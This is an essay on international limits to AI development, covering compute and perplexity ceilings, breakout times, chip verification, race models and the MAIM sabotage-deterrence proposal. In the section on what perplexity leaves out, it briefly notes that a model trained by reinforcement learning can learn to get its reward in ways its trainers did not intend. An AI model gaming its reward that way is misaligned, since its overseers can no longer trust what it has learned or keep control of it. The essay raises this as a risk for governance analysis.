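One approach limits compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. States would have to register and monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and ban research into more efficient training. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland cites this plan as an example of the international deal that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would like to see.

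In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting what models can do instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

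log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. Researchers also call this average the loss, and a lower loss is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures below, which are for OpenAI's own models tested on company code kept out of their training. The last column converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

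| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete standard. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed a series of such limits, which could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

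Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. In September, its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

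### How long a breakout would take

If a treaty forbids training runs of 10^28 operations or more, a state whose idle chips can do 10^21 operations a second could break it by finishing such a run in about 116 days. If the treaty also limited the state's chips to a total of 10^20 operations a second, the same run would take about 3.2 years. For a given cap on the size of a run, the number of available chips therefore determines how long governments have to respond to a violation.

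The table compares this treaty with the much lower limit that Scher and his colleagues drafted. It counts each H100 as 10^15 operations a second, roughly its rated speed. Real training runs usually reach less than half that speed, so they would take longer than the table shows.

| Forbidden run (operations) | H100s available to the cheater | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 1,000,000 | 116 days |
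| 10^28 | 100,000 | 3.2 years |
| 10^24 | 100 | 116 days |
| 10^24 | 16 | 2 years |

Under the lower limit, a cheater needs only 100 chips to finish a training run in 116 days, so the draft treaty has to track clusters as small as 16 chips. A hundred H100s would fit in a small room, whereas a million are hard to hide because they use roughly as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. A low ceiling is therefore harder to verify than a high one, as Schelling found for missiles and Coe and Vaynman found in their model of inspection. But the high ceiling allows systems that people who fear a loss of control most want to prevent.

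In the 116-day case, the state can own its chips openly and use them to serve customers until the day it breaks the treaty by starting the forbidden run. The American warheads that New START allowed in storage posed a similar problem, except that putting them back on missiles would have taken physical work at known bases.

Fewer chips give a rival more time to respond to a breakout, but they do not by themselves reduce the cheater's lead. If a rival with equal chips discovers the breakout after 60 days and starts its own run, it finishes 60 days behind, whether a run takes 116 days or 3.2 years. The rival has only 56 days before the cheater finishes the shorter run, but about three years before it finishes the longer one, which is long enough to negotiate, impose sanctions or offer a settlement. Schelling expected countries that had abolished nuclear weapons to race each other to rebuild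 them in a crisis, and large stocks of idle chips would make such a race possible with AI.

### The limit that weakens every year

A given amount of compute can train a more capable model each year, whereas a nuclear warhead in storage does not become more powerful. The research group Epoch AI explains that better software allows developers to reach the same capability with less training compute. If software improvements cut the requirement to a third each year, a capability that needs 10^28 operations today would need only 10^27 after about 25 months. A state could then reach that capability without violating the treaty.

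Better software also shortens a breakout. A state limited to 10^20 operations a second could wait about 14 months for its researchers to improve their methods, then train for 11 months, and finish in a little over two years instead of 3.2. To preserve the original warning time, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limits on both chips and training runs. Scher and his colleagues propose banning the research to avoid this, but researchers can do much of that work with small experiments, which are much harder to detect than a data centre.

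Here perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures what a model has learned rather than the number of operations used to train it. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Any one-sided limit puts the leader's position at risk when rivals are close behind. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. A company that stopped for half a year could lose its whole lead. Lifland thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with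 China is probably necessary.

### What perplexity leaves out

After pretraining, reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Pachocki's measure does not depend on this stage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give examples that Kaplan used to show how much this matters. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

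| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes nearly all the progress in that period to training done after pretraining and to the change to models that reason before they answer.

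A limit on pretraining alone would leave other kinds of training unrestricted, just as the 1972 launcher freeze did not limit the warheads on each missile. Kaplan expects such a limit to push companies into more reinforcement learning, and warns that this may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to get the reward in ways its trainers did not intend, so the limit could make loss of control more likely.

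In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this kind. This suggests that a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, though the plausible range for the remaining speed is about a third to three-quarters of the current speed. The effect could be smaller because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

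The numbers are also easy to distort. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. A model that divides the same text into more tokens has a lower score per token even if its predictions are no better. If GPT-4 used 30 per cent more tokens, its score would fall from 0.91 to 0.70, inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Several OpenAI researchers replied that this is simple to correct, and they are right, since a tester can divide by the number of characters instead. But each company currently tests on its own private code, so only the trends are comparable. A shared secret test, run by an outsider, would solve most of this problem.

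Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could read the training code and data. They might also disagree with the company about whether an unusual training method was cheating.

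Even an honestly reported score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose every question has two possible answers. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent gets every question right and has a loss of 0.51. A second model gives the right answer 99 per cent on nine questions out of ten and 5 per cent on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its loss is 0.31, so its perplexity is also lower.

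Perplexity is still useful because it falls as models improve, takes few resources to measure, and would be harder for a company to dispute than a general promise to be careful. But if it were the only limit in an agreement between rivals, much of their competition could continue.

### Stored-up progress

A limit on capability also creates a distinct breakout risk. If companies stop training stronger models but keep looking for better methods, they accumulate unused discoveries. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that then broke the limit could quickly return to roughly the path it would have followed without the limit. A spy could also steal the discoveries and give them to a rival that had never accepted the limit.

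OpenAI's figures suggest how large the jump might be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI evaluator METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes five to six months at the recent rate and over three years at the earlier one. If everyone stopped at 0.76 for a year while research continued at the recent pace, the first company to break the limit might train a model with a score of 0.60. Nobody has seen what a model with that score can do. The extrapolation is rough, because improvements found on paper may fail in a large training run and research probably slows when nobody can test it at full scale.

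Larsen and his colleagues still favour the limit because they think time gained now may be worth a faster catch-up later. Their argument is reasonable if the main fear is losing control of AI and researchers use the time well. It is less convincing for stability between states, because the stored discoveries increase what a government could gain by suddenly breaking the limit. Larsen and his colleagues would prefer an agreement that also restricted research on pretraining methods. Compute limits have a similar drawback, since a company that has moved its chips away from research can move them back.

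Pausing one activity may achieve little when the rest of the work goes on, as Amodei's delay illustrates. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that putting off pretraining for six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continued. Nobody can yet check the assumptions in the model of AI progress behind this estimate, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the delay to change the race much. The delay may still have been worthwhile for its stated purposes of improving alignment and the security of the AI model's weights.

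Altman and Brockman's proposal sets no numerical limit, so we cannot yet judge whether it passes a test for breakout. They say that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A company that has put itself at a disadvantage this way has good reason to want the next pause to bind its competitors too.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

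Schelling thought that two sides who could count each other's missiles might stop at a modest number. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models an AI race in which the danger is an accident caused by haste, not an attack, and knowing more about a rival can increase that danger.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. If the winner chose a safety level of s, its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

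With two teams, the model gives the following results:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose s = μ/(2e).
- If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by d, the leader chooses s = d/e.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. The table gives the average chance of disaster when e is one half. A small μ means skill matters little compared with taking risks.

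| What the teams know | Skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | Skill matters a lot (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 78% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 23% |

Whether skill matters a little or a lot, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability or each other's. Once each team knows its own, the effect of publishing both teams' capabilities depends on how much skill matters. Publishing reduces the danger when skill matters little and increases it when skill matters a lot. A team that learns it is far ahead can be careful, while two teams that learn they are level both cut corners on safety.

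Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Without a limit, this may encourage them to hurry, but if everyone obeys a limit, the same scores reassure them that nobody is racing ahead. The model covers only the case without a limit and is very simple, with one race, one winner and no chance to steal or copy. Perhaps its most useful result, though the least surprising, is that less enmity makes the race safer whatever the teams know.

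### Offence and defence as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled invasions and attacks on software and found that extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. An army too small to cover its border leaves gaps, and a larger invading army can exploit more of them. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, the gaps disappear.

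For software, imagine a program with 100 flaws, where attacker and defender search independently and each finds any given flaw with probability q. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone discovered:

usable flaws = 100 × q × (1 − q)

If the attacker and defender each find 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker can use the 9 per cent that it finds and the defender misses. That share rises to 25 per cent when each side finds half the flaws, then falls to 9 per cent when each finds 90 per cent and to about 1 per cent when each finds 99 per cent. A ceiling that held AI near the middle of this range would preserve the most dangerous level of ability, so either raising or lowering it would help.

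The software example assumes that the defender repairs flaws as fast as it finds them. If it repairs only half of them, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as the ceiling rises, from about 10 to 50, and a lower ceiling is always safer. Defenders may fall behind in this way because people have to install repairs on a great many machines, and they do that more slowly than AI finds flaws. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old.

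Other military uses may never reach a stage that favours the defender. In the earlier example of a country with 100 mobile missiles, better searching reduced the number that would survive an attack from 82 to 19. A single ceiling on general capability would apply to all these uses, although the safest level for one may be dangerous for another.

### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg wrote their article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation that has long been sceptical of arms control. They think that limits on AI rest on a category error. "Count-and-cap" verification suits weapons, they argue, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over its ingredients: chips, factories, skilled people and energy. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would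 see no change in any inventory. (They note that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.)

They also expect China to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies did not. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about but did not punish. They propose instead that the United States deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, software and expertise they need, and advance its own AI as fast as possible.

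The point about general-purpose technology is strong against limits on how people use AI, but weaker against limits on large training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips in a few places. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of export controls depends on this too, since it works only if officials can track the chips. They report that men in Singapore allegedly lied about where servers with restricted chips were going, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. These leaks weaken the case for export controls as much as the case for a treaty on chips, and a treaty would at least give inspectors a right to look inside China.

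A policy of denial could also push a rival toward preventive war, as the loss of its oil supply helped push Japan in 1941. China is far less desperate because it can make some chips itself. But a strategy designed to leave a nuclear-armed rival further behind each year gives that rival a reason to act early if it believes the lead will be decisive.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that China may want limits because it is behind, but which country would gain depends on what the limit covers. A ceiling on capability set at the American level would let China catch up and then hold both countries there. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American advantage, much as a freeze on missiles in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind. An acceptable agreement might have to combine both kinds of limit.

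### Checking the chips

Several researchers have worked on ways to verify compliance without trusting the other side. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to show how each recorded model was trained.

Random checks are good at detecting large runs. If a forbidden run uses 100,000 of a country's million registered chips, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one. A cheater could reduce that chance to about 39 per cent by using only 10,000 chips, but a run of 10^28 operations would then take more than 30 years. The checks would miss chips that were never registered, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, which makes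 tracking easier.

Chips could also enforce a limit themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) describes chips that exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group, which would make it hard to combine many small clusters into one large one. It also describes chips that need a new licence from time to time to keep working. In the 116-day example, a state whose licences lasted 30 days could complete only about a quarter of its forbidden run before the chips stopped. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible version. Each chip would have a small secure processor that checks whether a computation follows agreed rules, inside a case that disables the chip if someone tries to open it.

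A secure processor could avoid much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Like the sensor at the missile plant under the 1987 treaty, it could confirm that a run stayed within the limit without disclosing the model, the data or the run's purpose.

However, a government that could withhold licences for another country's chips could switch off much of that country's AI just before attacking it. By Schelling's criteria, the treaty would then have created a first-strike weapon. Issuing licences long in advance would reduce that danger but make breakout easier, since a 120-day licence is long enough to finish the 116-day run. Each country could more safely license its own chips and give the other only proof that they were within the limits, but a government that decided to break out could then renew its own licences.

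Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that two hostile governments would trust. A state physically holds its chips and has years to attack their defences, and the many chips already in use lack the necessary hardware. The work shows that verification is possible in principle, but states could not rely on it now.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley observed this of the test-ban talks, where the two sides argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. A dispute over whether to sample 50 chips or 300 could end the same way, and the discovery of a way to train on widely scattered chips could upset the negotiations as suddenly as decoupling upset the test-ban talks.

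### Where the comparison with missiles fails

The largest difference between AI and missiles is that a trained model can be copied. A spy who steals the plans of a missile still has to build it, but one who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. A ceiling on the computing power used for training also does not limit the number of copies. If one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, chips that can perform 10^21 operations a second could run ten million copies. An agreement to limit the military use of AI would have to cover the total quantity of chips and the security of the models, as well as the size of training runs.

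A strict ceiling on AI would cost far more than a missile treaty did. Governments owned the missiles that SALT covered and could dismantle them without hurting the civilian economy, but private companies own most advanced AI and serve their customers with the same chips a ceiling would restrict. The cost would grow as AI became more useful.

AI also has no close equivalent to the 100 surviving missiles in Schelling's calculation. Those missiles protected a country because they could punish an attacker. A country that has been overtaken in AI has no reserve of AI that could punish its rival for taking the lead. Its main protection is still its nuclear force, so limits on AI that can find submarines or mobile missiles might do more for stability between states than a general ceiling on AI, if anyone could verify compliance.

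The risk of losing control of AI makes restraint easier than it is with missiles. A government that successfully breaks a missile limit gains an advantage, but one that breaks an AI limit and loses control of the result may be the first to suffer. Leaders who believe in this danger have a selfish reason to respect the ceiling even when they cannot watch each other closely. If they don't believe in it, they see only the possible advantage, and the ceiling has to rely on chip counts and inspectors. Even one leader who dismisses the danger may be enough to make the others fear being left behind.

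## The threat to sabotage rival AI projects

A country that falls behind in AI may try to stop the leader before the lead becomes decisive. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed basing a system of deterrence on that possibility. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that tried to become the sole owner of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task.

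They argue that rivals have reason to fear such a project because its owner may be able to dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if its owner loses control of the AI.

### From spying to missiles

A state would first have to detect a dangerous project, mostly by spying on foreign AI companies and their data centres. It would then warn the project's owner which activities it would not tolerate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives "intelligence recursion" as the main example, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. If the owner ignored the warning, the state would start with mild sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney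 lists further steps that a desperate government might take, including assassinating researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the rival country to wreck its electronics.

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

They propose several measures to make the threat less dangerous. Governments would discuss their thresholds and agree on an order of escalation, so that nobody mistook a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. Governments would also let others verify where their chips were and inspect their data centres. Delaney adds that those who want the scheme to work should put data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also not use the very best cybersecurity,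 because a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it with software has less need to use missiles.

### Two opposite verdicts on protection

Deliberately leaving something valuable open to attack looks like a mistake by the standards of nuclear stability. In the RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because it depends on each side being able to destroy the other's AI projects.

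Judged by what a state gains from moving first, protecting missiles improves stability but protecting AI projects weakens it, because the first moves are different. With missiles, the first move is an attack on the other side's weapons, and protecting those weapons discourages it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to discourage a rush to build superintelligence, which is more likely to succeed if the project is protected. But sabotage is also a way of moving first, and it is easier when a project is exposed.

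Data centres could serve as hostages, as cities do in Schelling's exchange of hostages. A state that wrecked its rival's data centres would leave the rival's hackers and missiles intact, and might soon lose its own data centres in return. If both sides had about as much to lose, the vulnerability of their data centres alone would not give either side much reason to strike first.

The comparison with cities is imperfect because an AI project, unlike a city, might eventually produce the means to disarm a rival by blocking further sabotage. As it nears that point, it becomes more like a missile in a weak silo, which its owner fears losing and its rival fears leaving alone. Some states also have few data centres for rivals to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals'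 best models.

A simple calculation shows when exposure would tempt a worried government. Let d be the chance that a rival's project will let it dominate the government's country, and L the cost of that. Sabotage prevents domination with probability s and starts a war with probability w, at a cost of W. Sabotage then looks better than doing nothing if

s × d × L > w × W

The table supposes that leaders consider war and domination equally bad. The probabilities are invented.

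| Rival's project | Method | Chance that it works | Chance of war | Looks better than doing nothing if the chance of domination exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Cyberattack | 80% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Hardened | Cyberattack | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Hardened | Missiles | 80% | 40% | 50% |

If leaders put the chance of domination at 10 per cent, they would sabotage an exposed project and leave a hardened one alone. At 60 per cent they would attack either, but they would use hackers against the exposed project and missiles against the hardened one, so hardening would raise the risk of war from 2 per cent to 40 per cent. On these figures, hardening is safer when leaders put the chance at 10 per cent, and exposure is safer when they put it at 60. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry about the second case in *Against racing to AGI*, writing that deterrence would rest on threats of ballistic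 attack alone if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage.

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If a project will be just as exposed next month, a nervous rival can use the month to collect evidence and negotiate. If the owner is moving the project underground, the rival's best opportunity for sabotage ends when the move is complete. Hardening may therefore be most dangerous while it is under way, even if both sides would be safer once it was finished. If a state hardened its project while refusing transparency and talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of belligerent intentions. That could be badly wrong, because a company also needs strong security against criminals and terrorists.

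Several proposals still favour protecting AI projects. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, like the survivable forces of the Cold War. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals its models or attacks its data centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion that threats of retaliation for such attacks could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Both sides could keep building under that arrangement,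 so it does not address the fear that one of them will pull far ahead.

### Catching a project in time

MAIM fails if a state can finish a project before its rivals notice. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers may learn to train models across many scattered sites or in concealed data centres. Even when rivals can see a data centre, they can tell little about how capable the AI inside it is. In *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), David Abecassis argues that deterrence works only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. He fears that recursion could take only days or weeks.

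Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between recursion and superintelligence, and that today's leading projects need enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. If recursion came too close to superintelligence to serve as the threshold, transparency would let governments enforce an earlier one.

Their reply is reasonable for a recursion that lasts a year, but a faster recursion gives rivals more reason to intervene, because it turns a few months' head start into a bigger lead, and less time to do so. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice the recursion and agree on a response. If the recursion takes eight months, the rival has six months to start gently and escalate. If it takes ten weeks, the rival has about a week and may have to begin with its most violent option. Delaney thinks a slow takeoff might never produce a decisive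 lead and a very fast one might catch China unawares, so the scheme fits best at speeds in between.

### Where the line is

A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI progress is mostly gradual. If each step is only a little larger than the last, a rival may never find one that justifies an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem". Even the start of recursive self-improvement is hard to identify, because no obvious moment separates heavy AI assistance in building new AI systems from full automation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI agents already play a crucial role in this work.

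Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. States can easily stay well below it, since they do not need to attack the American power grid. But AI companies move toward automated research in the ordinary course of business, so they cannot keep well away from it.

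Hendrycks and Khoja write that, in the worst case, a rival would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company whose training run fails mysteriously may blame its own engineers, and if it suspects sabotage, it still has to guess which state objected and to what. For sabotage to work as a warning, the rival has to know who did it, and that knowledge makes retaliation more likely.

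In an earlier RAND critique, Mazarr and two colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's AI work almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. To some extent it would, but a government that has announced a threshold, prepared its attack and staked its reputation on acting will find it harder to ignore a doubtful report. The scheme is much riskier without reliable inspections.

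### When sabotage only delays

The RAND critics also argued that the threat might give a state little reason to stop its AI project. If the state would lose only the project to sabotage, it would lose about as much by giving the project up.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points to the state that builds it, and rivals would disable nine projects in ten. If sabotage destroys only the project, racing to build it is worth 10 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state races. If sabotage also destroys data centres worth 20 points, racing is worth minus 8 on average and the state stops. The threat therefore deters best when sabotage would destroy equipment the victim needs for other things, but such an attack is also more likely to bring retaliation.

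Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and rivals could steer it away from the riskiest methods by specifically threatening projects that use them. They hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments have a more reliable system of verification. They expect the threat to bring that system closer, because states have little reason to accept inspectors until they face something worse.

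Delaney is fairly sympathetic to the scheme but thinks it will probably not work as its designers hope. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and they are not fully independent, since China is less likely to begin sabotage if it expects the United States to fight.

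### How far retaliation might go

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If Mazarr is right, the most severe threat in the scheme is hard to believe, and the milder ones may be too weak to stop a country determined to continue its project.

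The defence is again that escalation would be gradual. China would not begin with missiles, and each limited attack would leave time for a settlement. Delaney thinks Washington would be more willing to settle if China also agreed to hold back its own AI development. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke a much harsher response.

Gradual escalation needs patient leaders, and there is some evidence that they would feel rushed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to a sudden advance in AI. Those who thought the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. These were only discussions, but leaders who share that belief,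 which is the premise of MAIM, would be the least likely to wait out a false alarm.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power has the most to fear from AI that could take away its ability to retaliate. To do that, the AI would have to help an attacker stop almost every warhead. Suppose a country has 600 warheads. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of them before launch and shot down 95 per cent of the rest, one or two would still get through on average. For a 90 per cent chance that none got through, both rates would have to be nearly 99 per cent.

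Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. Delaney notes that a government can keep its nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks. He expects methods such as swarms of tiny drones that might jam missile launchers to leave perhaps dozens of warheads usable. AI may also help the defender, for instance by making nuclear forces harder to destroy.

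Hendrycks and Khoja place less weight on any single weapon than on how fast the leader could invent and field new ones. This is the better form of the argument, because a country can prepare countermeasures to weapons it knows about. But the leader would still have to manufacture and install interceptors and underwater sensors. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with years between some discoveries and their practical use. During those years a rival could build more missiles or better decoys, which would be far less dangerous than bombing data centres. The rival would have less warning of purely digital weapons.

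Rendall and colleagues also mention the opposite view, that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason for humility, but it does not help a government decide whether a particular project is dangerous enough to attack, since the same could be said of every project.

Current evidence suggests that defeating nuclear deterrence would be very hard, though nobody can rule it out. But a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still attack. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat, so the fear that MAIM relies on may not yet be widespread in Beijing.

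### Convincing a rival that it will survive

The leading country could also try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this possibility in a sentence, writing that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence.

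An aggressive state can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one, so Patell and Guest look for signals that would burden the aggressive state more. Simply spending money to show good intentions fails this test. Both kinds of state want to avoid being attacked while they build the AI, but the aggressive one also hopes to dominate its rivals afterwards. It has more to gain, so it would willingly spend as much as the peaceful one.

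A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle. The United States could stake its reputation on a public pledge, but a country that had escaped all foreign pressure might not care much about its reputation. Its leaders could also change, or their aims could change once they had the power. Patell and Guest therefore consider a more concrete penalty. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This is another exchange of hostages, though only one side hands any over. But the chips might be worth very little compared with what the United States would gain by attacking.

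Developers could also remove the option of attacking. They could train AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, or build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using secure chips to assure other states that AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. Nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to know that there was no secret system without the restriction. Ordinary scientific research by a permitted system might still lead to new weapons.

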